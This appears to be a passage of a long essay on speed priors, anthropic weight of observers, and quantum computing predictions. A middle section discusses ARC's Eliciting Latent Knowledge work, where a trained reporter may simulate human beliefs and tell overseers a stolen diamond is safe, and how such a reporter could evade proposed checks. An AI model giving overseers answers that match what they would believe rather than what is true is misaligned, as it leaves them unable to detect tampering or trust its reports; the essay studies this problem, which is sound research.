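A longer experience doesn't change this. The theorem that slow programs lose all their weight in the long run applies only when one program's running time grows strictly faster than the other's, but averaging is slower only by a fixed factor of 2^76. The theorem could apply to a bridge that reread all the earlier moments at each new one, but for 2^23 moments the rereading would add only 22 bits under separate charging and almost nothing under joint charging.

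### Light keeps records and air scrambles them

The second premise is true of only some microscopic information. Physicists who work on quantum Darwinism study how information about an object spreads into its surroundings. *Quantum Darwinism* (2009) gives the example of a reader who intercepts only a fraction of the photons that a page scatters. Other photons carry the same information, so other people can read the page too.

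Photons make good records because they hardly affect one another after they leave the page. *The Objective Past of a Quantum Universe* (2013) contrasts them with air molecules, which keep colliding. The collisions spread the information over more and more molecules, until no small group of neighbouring molecules contains it. In the extreme case, the object and its surroundings end up in a random joint state. According to *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022), a reader then needs half of the surroundings to learn about the object, so there are only two copies of the information. If the surroundings are 10^23 molecules, just reading half of them takes about 2^75 steps, and unscrambling the information may take many more.

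Under separate charging, the bridge that reconstructs a thought from the air loses weight, as the argument predicts. It loses weight relative to a bridge that reads a few photons or ions as well as to one that reads a whole nerve, because the time charge penalizes scrambled information at any scale. Reading the air doesn't by itself incur this penalty, since a bridge with access to the whole history can read the molecules as they were before they collided.

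The conclusion that large-scale bridges gain weight can still hold in three cases: a bridge reads a sample instead of everything, many bridges read the same large object, or the world program leaves out the particles.

### Reading a sample

The pointer's atoms all move together, so a bridge needs to average only enough of them to cancel out their jiggling. Suppose the atoms jiggle independently and the pointer has two possible positions, separated by a hundredth of the distance each atom typically strays from its place. The average of n atoms strays √n times less than one atom, so with a million atoms the two positions are ten standard errors apart. A bridge that picks the position nearer to the average makes a mistake about once in 3.5 million readings.

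Taking a million steps per reading adds 20 bits under separate charging, while the full average adds 76. Greater accuracy adds very few bits. A megabyte of readings would contain about two mistakes, and doubling the sample would reduce the expected number to about six millionths while adding only one bit.

The same is true of records in light. Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, modelled a tiny sphere in a superposition, a quantum state that combines two positions, and calculated how much a given share of the scattered photons would reveal about its position. The share a reader needs grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. By their formula, reducing the missing information from a tenth to a millionth takes about seven times as many photons, which adds less than three bits to the charge for running time.

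Sampling reduces the disadvantage of the large-scale bridge from 76 bits to 20. A single atom would still be quicker to read, but in this example it would indicate the wrong position 49.8 per cent of the time. A program has to print the experience exactly, so a bridge that read one atom would have to correct almost half the readings, and a list of those corrections is about as long as the experience itself. The sample therefore has the lower total for any experience much longer than 20 bits. For a megabyte of experience, the difference is about eight million bits.

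Nerves are probably closer to this noisy pointer than to one whose atoms barely move. Whether a nerve fires depends on the voltage across its membrane, which reflects the balance of many ions, and the position of one ion gives very little information about it. A bridge has to combine the positions of many ions or read something that responds to their combined effect, such as the proteins that open when the voltage changes. This is a good reason to expect bridges to read fairly large things, but it has nothing to do with time. The corrections add to the program's length, so M favours the sample too, by 20 bits more than separate charging does.

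### Many addresses for one object

If one atom's position is accurate enough, a bridge can read any of the pointer's 10^23 atoms. It can round the atom's position to the nearest mark on the dial, so bridges that read different atoms all print the same output. Each atom's address takes 300 bits, but the addresses have a combined weight of 10^23 × 2^(−300), or about 2^(−224), the same as a single 224-bit address. In general, a large object's advantage over a fact that only one atom records is the logarithm of the number of equally good addresses, here 76 bits.

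The gain depends on adding up the weights of programs. M does this, and so do both speed priors that Filan and colleagues compare. Kt uses only the program that minimises length plus log time, so extra addresses of the same length and speed don't change it.

A short address can achieve the same thing. A bridge can name the pointer's location with 224 bits and read the first atom it finds there, instead of using 300 bits to name a particular atom. Under M, this one program has about as much weight as all the individual addresses together. Under S_Fast, which counts length twice, it has much more, with a weight of 2^(−448) compared with a total of 2^(−524) for 10^23 addresses of 300 bits. Large objects are easier to find because they can be located with shorter addresses, and this advantage exists even without a time charge.

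Light adds further addresses. Riedel and Zurek calculate that after one microsecond in sunlight, a grain of dust one micrometre across leaves about 100 million records of its position in the scattered photons. This figure is probably much too high, because their formula assumes a grain much smaller than the light's wavelength, and only about 5,000 photons of sunlight would hit a grain this size in a microsecond. But even a few thousand records per microsecond would add up to billions per second, which would be worth about 32 bits.

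The records also depend on the lighting. Riedel and Zurek found that light coming equally from all directions would leave no redundant records, because the photons' directions would already be completely random and couldn't store anything more. They consider such lighting very unnatural, since sunlight and lamplight always come more from some directions than from others.

### A world program without particles

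The argument for large-scale bridges is much stronger if we drop the assumption that the program simulates particles. A coarse world program computes only large-scale variables, such as pointer positions, air pressure and nerve voltages. Reading any of them takes a few steps, so the first premise becomes true. A bridge that needs a particular ion can't be used with this program.

The larger effect is on the time to compute the world. If one variable replaces every 10^23 particles, the program runs about 2^76 times as fast. It can also take longer time steps. A simulation of atoms needs steps of around 10^(−15) seconds to follow their vibrations, while about 10^(−5) seconds is short enough for a nerve impulse. This makes the program another 10^10 times as fast, which is worth 33 bits. Suppose that the coarse rules are 50 bits longer than the laws for particles and that the whole world can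 be simplified to this extent. With the same 300-bit address, the totals are:

| World program | M | Kt, joint charging | S_Fast, joint charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every particle | 1,300 | 1,699 | 2,999 |
| Large-scale variables | 1,350 | 1,673 | 3,023 |
| Large-scale variables, longer time steps | 1,350 | 1,640 | 2,990 |

M favours the world of particles because its laws are shorter. Kt favours the coarse world even under joint charging, where sampling and averaging made no difference. S_Fast favours the coarse world only with the longer time steps. Simplifying the world can save up to 399 bits, while changing how a bridge uses the pointer can save at most 76.

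The two programs are also rival theories of the world. A person can switch from a bridge that reads one atom to one that reads a million and still believe in the same atoms, but accepting the coarse program means believing in a world where pointers contain no atoms.

*Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* makes a similar inference about quantum mechanics. It assumes that a classical computer must do exponentially more work as a quantum world splits into more branches, so it favours a theory with a single history. Its example is pilot wave theory, in which a wave guides particles that have definite positions. The post accepts that this theory might need a longer program, but considers it exponentially better once time counts. The example is poor, because in the usual version of the theory the wave still contains all the branches, and a program would have to compute them. But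 the reasoning is the same as for the coarse world, where a shorter running time makes up for longer laws.

Real coarse laws are probably more than 50 bits longer. The laws for particles determine numbers such as a fluid's viscosity or a membrane's conductance, but a coarse program has to include them explicitly. Stating one of these numbers to one part in a million takes about 20 bits, so two or three would use up the 50.

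The coarse program must also reproduce the experience exactly, including details that depend on microscopic events, such as when a Geiger counter clicks. It can't compute these events, so it has to store their outcomes. If one bit in 100,000 of a megabyte-long experience depends on them, the program needs about 80 extra bits, which is more than the coarse world's entire advantage in the table.

This objection assumes that the detailed program can compute the outcomes from simple initial conditions. If the outcomes are truly random, the detailed program can't compute them either. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has written in favour of UDASSA, points out that locating someone who has just seen a random coin toss includes specifying how the coin landed. In that case, both programs contain the same 80 bits and the coarse world keeps its advantage. How much a time charge favours large-scale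 worlds therefore depends partly on whether the randomness in our experience is fundamental.

### Thick wires

Christiano used the idea that large things have more addresses to settle a puzzle about simulated minds. Suppose a computer two atoms thick is simulating a person, and somebody slices it into two computers, each one atom thick, that both continue the simulation. If the two thin computers together count for more than the thick one did, the slicing has created something of moral importance. It's hard to say when this happens, because the layers might have been able to run independently before the cut, or might continue to synchronize after it.

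Christiano concluded that the thick computer has the same weight as both thin ones together. Under UDASSA, a program can find the simulation in either layer, so there are two equally long descriptions both before and after the cut. This implies that a simulated person in a computer with thicker wires has more weight, although the person would feel no difference.

Wei Dai asked whether anyone would accept the consequences. The owner of the two-atom computer might offer the person simulated on it a choice between moving to a one-atom computer and tossing a coin, with the simulation ending on tails. Both options halve the person's weight, so anyone who judged by weight alone would have to be indifferent between them.

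Carlsmith objects to the earlier step of counting layers. Counting them makes sense if the bridge picks out atoms or points in space, but it might instead pick out computers or patterns of cause and effect, and a thick computer is still only one computer. Nobody knows which of these extraction programs is the shortest. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with people in numbered rooms who wear hats of different sizes, with pigeons on the hats singing different songs. The room number, the hat size or the song might give the shortest description of a person, and he sees no way to work out which.

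One commenter described a bridge that finds the computer at some early time and then follows it, so thickness doesn't matter. If the computer loses a layer, the instructions barely change, so the person's weight stays about the same. If the computer splits, the bridge needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, so each half gets half the weight.

A time charge gives several answers, depending on what the program computes:

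| Program | Effect of doubling the thickness of the wires |
|---|---|
| Simulates the whole world, reads one atom | gains 1 bit |
| Simulates the whole world, averages the wire, separate charging | loses 1 bit |
| Simulates only the computer's atoms, reads one atom | no change |
| Simulates only the computer's logic | no change |

The rows show effects on the total weight under S_Kt. In the first row, the number of addresses doubles and the time to simulate the world hardly changes, so Christiano's conclusion holds. In the second, one bridge reads twice as many atoms. In the third, the number of addresses and the time to run the simulation both double, so the two effects cancel. In the last, the program never represents the wires, so their thickness can't affect the weight.

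The time charge favours a program that runs the computer's logic directly, if its instructions are short enough, because it avoids simulating both the wires and the rest of the universe. But a simulated person's full program may be very long, and the lower time charge can offset at most 399 bits of that length. If a long history produced that program inside the world, simulating the history may still carry a lower total penalty for length and time. So a time charge weakens the case for thick wires but does not refute it.

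The time charge also doesn't show which extraction program is best, which was Carlsmith's complaint. It makes the question answerable in principle, but trying every program that could beat the standing example's address bridge under Kt would take more than 2^1,699 steps.

### Why am I not a quark?

Carlsmith also asks why, if UDASSA is right, he is not a quark. The world program already contains the language of physics, and a bridge could use it to pick out a quark and print some data about it. Picking out an observer seems to require concepts such as "observer" or "observation", which even philosophers find hard to define. We should therefore have expected to be something simpler.

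One reply is that the concept of an observer may be easier to express than it looks. Carlsmith answers that anyone who says this only after noticing that they aren't a quark is adjusting the theory after its prediction failed. He adds that it may be unfair to expect UDASSA to explain why we are observers, since other theories of anthropics take that for granted and ask which observer we are.

If we do take it for granted, Carlsmith's experience rules out the quark, because a program that prints data about a quark doesn't print what he sees, however short and fast it is. Before anyone looks at the data, though, the quark has the advantage, and a time charge can only increase that advantage while the world stays the same. Suppose a bridge to the first quark in the list takes ten bits and a few steps. Its total is then 90 bits lower than the 100-bit search bridge's, both under M and under Kt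 with joint charging. With separate charging, the search is so slow that the 300-bit address becomes the best way to reach the observer, and the quark's advantage grows to almost 300 bits.

A coarse world program can remove this rival by leaving quarks out of the simulation. But the simulated world still contains things that are easier to pick out than a person, such as the air pressure at the first point on its grid, so Carlsmith could ask why he isn't one of those instead.

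## A worked case: choosing a translator between an AI's model and a human's by its running time

Nobody can search through every possible bridge, but choosing between a few becomes an engineering problem when the "world" is a model running on somebody's computer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, gives the fullest published discussion of making this choice by running time. Its first author is Paul Christiano, who also argued that thicker wires give a simulated person more weight. The paper is about how to get true answers from an AI model that has inferred more about a situation than its users can see.

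### The diamond and the reporter

The example is a vault that protects a diamond. A trained model, the predictor, takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts the video that would follow. Another program searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would still show a diamond, although the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering to get the video right.

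Christiano and colleagues want to train a second program, the reporter, that takes the predictor's internal state and a question, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and outputs an answer. The predictor corresponds to a world program and the reporter to a bridge rule, except that the reporter maps the predictor's state to a human's concepts instead of an observer's experience.

To make the problem precise, they suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. Inference means calculating the probabilities of the unobserved variables from the observed ones. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor's net has a variable for what is at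 each point in space.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, calculates the human's variables from the predictor's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and checks whether the diamond is in the vault. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and calculates what a person would conclude from them.

People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and in those situations the two reporters agree. They disagree when the tampering leaves no sign that a person would notice, because the simulator then answers that the diamond is safe. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains that the simulator gives this answer because it reasons much as people do, not because it is trying to look good to them. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the simulator fits them better than the other reporter does,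 since it reproduces the mistakes.

Better feedback can't remove the ambiguity. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn, every fully capable model simulates the evaluator. They also proved that training may still produce a simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. This second theorem assumes that the training method doesn't favor any of the equally capable models over the others. A penalty on the reporter's length or running time would favor some of them, so the theorem leaves open whether such a penalty could work.

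### Why the shorter reporter may be the wrong one

A penalty on length seems at first to favour the translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, even to answer one question, while the translator needs only the definitions of the concepts in that question.

But the simulator's length depends only on the human's model, while the translator gets longer as the predictor's model gets more complex. A predictor that represents the world as rigid bodies needs a fairly simple translation. The definition of "a person in the room" gets longer as the predictor moves from rigid bodies to molecules, then atoms, then quantum fields. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit to this growth, so for a large enough predictor the simulator is shorter.

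They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life. The predictor tracks every cell, while the people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 and infer from the changing counts that there are objects with simple properties, such as a size of 5 and diagonal motion at speed 1. The simulator needs only a list of these properties. The translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object and must compare it with the grid cell by cell. If an object has a billion cells and its pattern has no shorter description, the translator needs a billion bits for that object alone. With large enough patterns, the translator is both longer and slower than the simulator.

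### Reusing the predictor's inference

The case for a time penalty, like the case for a length penalty, starts from the observation that the simulator must do inference across the human's whole net to answer even one question, while the translator can look the answer up. The translator's advantage also seems to disappear as the predictor grows, because if the predictor's net has 10^13 variables, answering almost any question might mean looking at a great many of them.

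The comparison also depends on how long the simulator runs. Exact inference in a realistic net is far too slow, so the simulator can only do the best inference possible in the time it has. With more time it answers more questions correctly, and it may need a great deal of time to match the translator on hard questions. The translator avoids this work because it can reuse the results of inference the predictor has already done. A bigger predictor does more inference, so there is more to reuse.

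Reuse may also shorten the translator, but by no more than the length of the human's model, which stays fixed as computers improve. The time saved has no such limit, because it can equal all the computation a simulator would spend on inference.

Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample in which the training questions don't require hard inference in the human's net. If the simulator can answer them all within a fixed time, a large enough predictor again makes the translator slower. The world contains extremely hard inference problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but the predictor might also fail to solve them, and then the translator would have no answer to reuse. A useful training question must be one that the predictor has solved and that the simulator can solve only with a great deal of computation.

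They still considered this approach more promising than their earlier ones, since a clever choice of questions might give the translator a large enough advantage. They would also be satisfied if the best reporter merely contained a direct translator as one of its parts, because people might be able to extract that part.

Comparing the simulator's answers across many situations is another way to increase the computation it needs. Suppose some innocent-looking action raises the chance of tampering to 49 per cent, and people don't realise this. The predictor then gives the diamond about a 50 per cent chance of looking safe, whereas people would give it 2 per cent. Because the simulator explains the safe-looking videos using a human's beliefs, it attributes half of them to tampering and half to a successful defence, and almost never to both. A penalty on such suspicious correlations would force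 it to give more consistent explanations. This might take little extra computation, because the simulator could use a model only twice the size of the human's to find where people go wrong, even if the predictor's model is 10^12 times the size of the human's.

### The price of a step

To be selected, the translator must run faster than the simulator and also reduce loss or computation by at least as much per extra bit of length as any other possible mapping does. Hubinger raises this objection in *Musings on the Speed Prior* and credits Christiano and colleagues with making it first.

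An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose the predictor takes 2^50 steps. The simulator has 10,000 bits and takes 2^40 steps per question. The translator is 100 bits longer but takes only 2^20 steps. A third reporter is the simulator with a 20-bit shortcut that reduces its time to 2^32 steps. If all three fit the training answers equally well, their totals in bits are:

| Penalty | Simulator | Simulator with shortcut | Translator |
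|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 10,000 | 10,020 | 10,100 |
| Length + log of the reporter's steps | 10,040 | 10,052 | 10,120 |
| Length + log of all steps, including the predictor's | 10,050 | 10,070 | 10,150 |
| Length + 1 bit per 2^30 reporter steps | 11,024 | 10,024 | 10,100 |
| Length + 1 bit per 2^20 reporter steps | 1,058,576 | 14,116 | 10,101 |

Both logarithmic penalties favour the plain simulator. The translator is about a million times as fast, but a logarithmic penalty reduces that to an advantage of only 20 bits. The advantage is even smaller when the penalty applies to the total number of steps, because both totals then include the predictor's 2^50 steps, which remove nearly all of the relative difference between the reporters.

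Christiano and colleagues' sample code instead uses a linear penalty, which adds a fixed multiple of the reporter's running time to its error score. Their hope depends heavily on this choice. If harder questions forced the simulator to take 2^50 steps, its total would rise by only ten bits under a logarithmic penalty on the reporter's steps, but by about a million bits under a linear penalty of one bit per 2^30 steps. With a linear penalty, counting the predictor's steps too would not change the ranking, because they add the same amount to every total.

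Even a linear penalty on running time selects the translator only if the rate is neither too low nor too high. At one bit per 2^30 steps, the translator beats the plain simulator but loses to the one with the shortcut. It beats both only if the rate is above about one bit per 54 million steps. Above about one bit per 106 steps, the translator would lose to a 20,000-bit table of the training answers that takes 2^10 steps per question, and the table would be useless for new questions.

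To avoid selecting tables, the penalty must give length substantial weight, and Hubinger argues that this brings back the original problem. If the translator can be arbitrarily longer than the simulator, its extra length can outweigh any given advantage in speed. Hubinger had found many additional penalties that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that worked without a length penalty. Circuit size balances length and time in a fixed way, with no weight to adjust. Hubinger saw no particular reason to expect that balance to be the right one, and none to rule it out.

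This objection rules out any guarantee that covers every possible predictor. It is weaker when the time penalty is used on a particular predictor whose translation happens to be short. In the example, a translator only ten bits longer than the simulator would score better than the simulator under either of the linear time penalties in the table.

### Paying for the predictor's work

A different penalty from Christiano and colleagues counts the reporter's own steps and every step the predictor took to calculate the values the reporter reads. In the vault, the predictor might first calculate that a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and only later whether the screen will rip and reveal the theft. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated the theft, but the simulator has to wait for the rest of the video because a person's conclusion depends on it. An address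 bridge that computes only the events leading up to an observer saves time in the same way.

The wrong reporter can also save time, because what people will believe is sometimes determined before what is true. A skilled robber might first rig the camera so that it always shows the diamond, then decide whether to take it. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can answer that the diamond is safe without computing the robber's decision. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions without producing a wrong answer, the penalty favours a reporter that uses it.

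### Reading the state or merely depending on it

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes a group of proposals that reward a reporter for answers that vary with the predictor's state. A state in which the diamond is safe and one in which it has been stolen can lead to identical videos. The plain simulator gives the same answer for both states, while the translator tells them apart.

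A modified simulator can defeat this test by using the predictor's state as a random seed. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, uses the digits of the state to pick one, and answers as if that one were real. Its answers now vary with the state, but for no relevant reason. Putnam's rock is similar, since it passes through a sequence of states that somebody has labelled as thoughts. Whenever the simulator is much shorter and faster than the translator, the version with the random seed is too, so a time penalty doesn't exclude it.

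Other proposals were to look for signs that a reporter contained a model of human reasoning. The Center replied that a simulator with deliberately scrambled code could show no recognisable resemblance to human reasoning and still be shorter and faster than a translator.

These cases raise the question of what it means for the predictor to have a piece of information. Alignment researchers have proposed three definitions. The broadest counts everything that anybody could infer from the predictor's activity. Under that definition, if the predictor has computed how some dominoes are arranged, the reporter would also have to compute how they fall, even if the predictor never did.

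The next definition scores a program as Levin complexity does, by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. The predictor has the answer to a question if some program with a score below a chosen limit L can read it from a record of the predictor's computation. An encrypted book in the predictor's memory would then add few answers, because decrypting it takes too long. The program must be right in every situation where it answers, since otherwise a program that always prints "yes" would qualify half the time.

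A low limit ensures that the program takes little computation to run, but it may still be hard to find. Levin search takes about 2^L steps to reach a program at the limit, or 2^10,120 steps for the translator in the example. The narrowest definition is meant to avoid this difficulty by requiring the predictor to represent the fact that it has the information, but nobody seems to have made this requirement precise.

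### Experiments on reading a model's state

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that selects a reporter by its running time, but recent experiments support the premise that a model's internal state can contain answers that take little computation to read. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 1,200 statements, half of them correct. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, could separate the correct statements from the false ones.

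The probe scored at most 0.60 (chance is 0.5) on the model's first four layers and about 0.95 from the sixteenth layer onwards. It still scored 0.90 on false statements made from the same words as the true ones, so it was not relying on word choice alone. The rise through the layers suggests that the model computes a judgment and the probe reuses it. But the researchers trained the probe on statements whose truth they knew, so the experiment does not test whether a time penalty would pick a translator when people can't check the answers.

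Other work tries to extract the information without a separate penalty on the reporter. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, then asks it to respond as if to an ideal one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a second personality, trained within the model and able to access its internal state, instead of an external decoder. The Alignment Research Center has turned to explaining how neural networks produce their outputs, which its executive director describes in *Returning to ARC* as a way to detect and correct misalignment.

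### From reporters to observers

The argument about reuse also applies to observers. A bridge that reads a brain's activity from the world's history reuses the world program's work. Under a logarithmic penalty, this reuse lowers the bridge's penalty much only if its running time is penalized separately from the world program's.

The linear penalty that most favors the translator is much harder to apply to locating an observer. Engineers have already built the predictor for another purpose, so they can leave out its running time and penalize only the reporter's. A world program is justified only by explaining the observer's experience, so its running time has to be counted. Under a linear penalty, as under a penalty of one bit per gate, storing the experience is penalized far less than simulating the world.

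The human answers also have no counterpart in the problem of locating an observer. In the vault, people want to know whether the diamond is really there, and their answers are imperfect evidence about it. The bridge, however, has to output the observer's experience itself. Someone fooled by a fake diamond still sees a diamond, so a bridge that reproduces the appearance makes no mistake.

Two bridges that agree on an observer's whole past can still disagree about what comes next, just as two reporters can agree on every training question and disagree on a new one. The vault's designers can add questions that require more computation from the simulator, but an observer can't choose harder experiences to tell the bridges apart, because it has only the ones that have already happened.

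## Which observers gain and lose weight: late, large and quantum worlds

A prior over programs assigns weight to possible futures as well as pasts. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber uses the speed prior to predict that the universe will not get many times older than it is now, that events which look random follow a hidden pattern, and that large quantum computers will not work well. His reason for all three is that whatever computes our world has limited resources.

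### How long the world will last

FAST gives every program twice as many steps in each phase as in the previous one, and S_Fast gives each phase half the probability of the previous one. Schmidhuber concludes that our history has at most a 50 per cent chance of continuing into the next phase, and at most a 2^(−n) chance of continuing through the next n phases. If the world program takes about the same time to compute each step of our history, the universe needs n more phases to last 2^n times as long as it has so far. Its chance of reaching 1,024 times its present age, or about 14 trillion years, is therefore at most one in 1,024.

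This bound depends on each step taking the same time to compute. If each step took longer than the last, doubling the universe's age would take more than one phase, and the chance would be lower still. If the early steps were much harder to compute than the later ones, the universe could grow far older within a single phase, and Schmidhuber makes an exception for that case. Even at a steady pace, the universe is unlikely to end soon. It is about five trillion days old, so its chance of ending tomorrow is about one in five trillion. For the same reason, late observers lose little weight, only one bit each time the universe's age doubles.

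Under a speed prior, a history has more weight than all its continuations combined. The prediction also depends on Schmidhuber's choice to treat the difference as the probability that the world ends. If we instead assume that the history continues and ask only what comes next, we divide by the total weight of the continuations. This removes the difference, so the prediction no longer follows.

Anything that takes t steps to compute has a weight of at most 1/t, so an infinite history has zero weight. An observer therefore can't learn that such a history is true, but can still predict its next digit, because that only requires comparing finite strings. In an earlier example, a 30-bit program printed ones forever and a 50-bit program printed a zero after a million ones. If both print one digit per step, S_Kt divides both weights by a million after a million digits, and the odds are still 2^20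 to one in favor of the shorter program. Schmidhuber adds that the world's actual program need not be the fastest one, or run on the machine we chose. Prediction still works if the speed prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the weight that the true distribution gives it.

### Whether randomness is real

Physicists usually treat the moment when a neutron decays as random. Schmidhuber expects to find that it is determined by a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output only looks random. The same generator might link the decays of distant neutrons, or measurements of entangled particles.

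In GUESS, the coin-tossing version of S_Fast, every bit a program reads halves its step budget. A program that reads N random bits must start with a budget of at least 2^N steps, which has a probability of about 2^(−N). All the worlds with 1,000 truly random yes-or-no events, whatever their outcomes, therefore have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−1,000). A generator that adds 100 bits to the world program lowers the probability by a factor of only 2^200, because S_Fast penalizes length twice. A generator is thus the more probable explanation once a world contains more than about 200 random events.

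S_Kt does not support this prediction. Each random bit halves an outcome's weight only once, and N random bits have 2^N possible outcomes, so the number of outcomes offsets the loss in each one's weight. True randomness therefore keeps its prior advantage of about 2^100 over the 100-bit generator, however many events there are. The 1/t postulate has the same ambiguity. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, it limits the probability of whatever FAST cannot compute within time t, and FAST needs about 2^N steps to reach a typical string of N random bits. In *The New AI*, it limits only the probability of what no method can compute in that time, and a program that contains the string can print it in about N steps.

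Schmidhuber has another argument, which doesn't depend on the choice of speed prior. An endless random sequence has no finite program, so a world that a finite program computes without outside input can't contain such a sequence. The argument only works if we already believe that such a program computes our world.

Finding the generator would confirm the prediction, but a failed search would prove little, because the generator's output might look as random as the digits of pi. Gaps in the data make the search harder. The pattern in the numbers from 1 to 100 is obvious when all of them are recorded, but not when only 7, 19, 54 and 57 are. Schmidhuber accepts that no fixed period of searching would refute the prediction, and suspects that the evidence is missing mainly because few people have looked.

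### Large quantum computers

Predictions about quantum computers are easier to test. Describing the state of n qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, can take 2^n numbers, and every known classical method for simulating arbitrary quantum computations takes exponential time. A world in which a large quantum computer works might therefore take far longer to compute than one in which it fails. Schmidhuber later softened the prediction in a lecture published as Serious Science's *Speed Prior*. He allows that machines for simulating quantum systems may work well, but still expects universal machines that can break codes to fail. This is a large concession, because simulating an arbitrary quantum system is as hard as any problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently.

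Recent experiments have removed one way the prediction might have come true. Qubits are prone to errors, so engineers spread the information in one protected qubit over many physical ones. The extra qubits also bring errors, and if those grew faster than the protection, large machines would never work. In 2025, a Harvard-led team combined the main parts of an error-corrected computer in a system of 448 atoms and brought its error rate below the threshold where adding qubits reduces errors, according to Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025). The study's lead author said that reaching millions of qubits would still take a lot of work.

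In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026), Lavasani, Reed and colleagues measured the effect on Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine. The error rate was about 550 per million rounds of error checking with 13 physical qubits per protected qubit, and it fell to 38 with 37 qubits and 5 with 73. The last figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs, so it is uncertain by a factor of nearly two. Google's Willow chip, which held the previous record, had a rate of about 772 per million, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

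These tests only stored information or applied Clifford gates, a limited set of operations that a classical computer can simulate efficiently. In a harder test, described in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a 64-qubit circuit with 314 non-Clifford gates and collected about 1,400 samples in 14 minutes. They estimate that current classical algorithms could not feasibly do the same. Other researchers simulated an earlier version of the experiment, which used a simpler layout, in about 159 hours of processor time. The method also discards every run in which it detects an error, which can't continue indefinitely as circuits grow.

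In December, Quantinuum (2026) announced a computation with a universal set of error-corrected operations, in which ordinary processors worked out the corrections fast enough to guide the rest of the run. The company plans a fully error-corrected machine for 2029. Breaking codes will take much larger machines than Helios. Londe (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimates that factoring the 2,048-bit numbers used in RSA encryption would take about 23,000 cat qubits and 3.14 days, if those qubits almost never suffer one of the two main types of error. So the prediction has not failed yet, but the obstacle that would have made it come true is shrinking.

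### What a success would refute

A speed prior on a classical machine also predicts that quantum computers of today's size will work. Simulating the 64-qubit circuit by brute force means updating 2^64 numbers for each of 2,336 two-qubit gates, which takes about 2^75 steps. The world in the standing example takes 2^399 steps, so under joint charging the circuit adds a negligible amount. Suppose that adding 100 bits to the world's program would make large quantum computers fail. Under S_Kt, the longer program gets more weight than the original only if the quantum computer has more than about 500 error-corrected qubits. Under S_Fast, which counts the 100 bits twice, the threshold is about 600.

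Factoring is a weaker test than it seems, because the world program might produce the right factors without simulating the quantum computer. By the standard estimate, the number field sieve, the fastest known classical method, takes around 2^117 steps to factor a 2,048-bit number and would take 2^399 steps for a number of about 41,000 bits. The program would need extra instructions to recognise which number the machine was factoring and run the sieve instead. The length of those instructions limits how strongly a success could count against the prior.

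If machines with thousands of error-corrected qubits work on problems that have no such shortcut, one of three assumptions is probably false: that the prior penalizes running time, that it measures this time on a classical machine, or that classical computers can't simulate quantum ones efficiently. The assumption about the machine is the easiest to give up. A quantum reference machine could run these computations quickly, so the prior could still penalize running time without predicting that such machines will fail.

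The assumption about classical simulation still stands after a recent proof that limits quantum speed-ups. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that an AI proved a conjecture he had made with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The proof rules out dramatic quantum speed-ups for answering yes-or-no questions about exponentially many random bits. Most researchers never expected such speed-ups. Factoring is a different sort of problem, and Aaronson says the proof does not rule out quantum supremacy, the ability of quantum computers to do what classical ones practically can't.

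### Existing as evidence

Schmidhuber starts from the prior and draws conclusions about what quantum computers can do. Leake reverses the argument in *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?*, taking quantum effects as given and asking what our existence implies about how much computation they require. BPP is the class of problems that classical computers can solve efficiently with random bits, and BQP is the class that quantum computers can solve efficiently. Most computer scientists believe BQP is larger.

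Leake imagines living in a simulation and having some control over the computer that runs it. In the first scenario, she makes the computer pause the simulation, calculate the billionth digit of pi, and resume only if the digit is even. If she finds that she still exists, she has evidence that the digit is even.

In the second scenario, the simulation resumes either way, but runs a trillion times slower if the digit is odd. Under M, an observer's existence is no evidence about the digit. If later steps have less weight, it is evidence that the observer was computed early, and so that the digit is even. With weights of 1/t, the odds favor an even digit by about a trillion to one, or 40 bits.

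Somebody notices the simulation resume in either case, so the inference works only if a low weight counts as a low probability. It also requires that this program supply most of Leake's weight. If another program produced the same experience without the delay, slowing this one down would affect Leake's weight much less.

In the third scenario, the computer simulates some complicated quantum phenomenon before each step of the simulation, using the fastest classical algorithm. If BQP is larger than BPP, this makes the simulation far slower, so an observer inside it can take their own existence as evidence that the two classes are equal. Leake thinks we are in much the same position, because our world contains quantum computers and double-slit experiments, and whatever runs our world has to compute their results.

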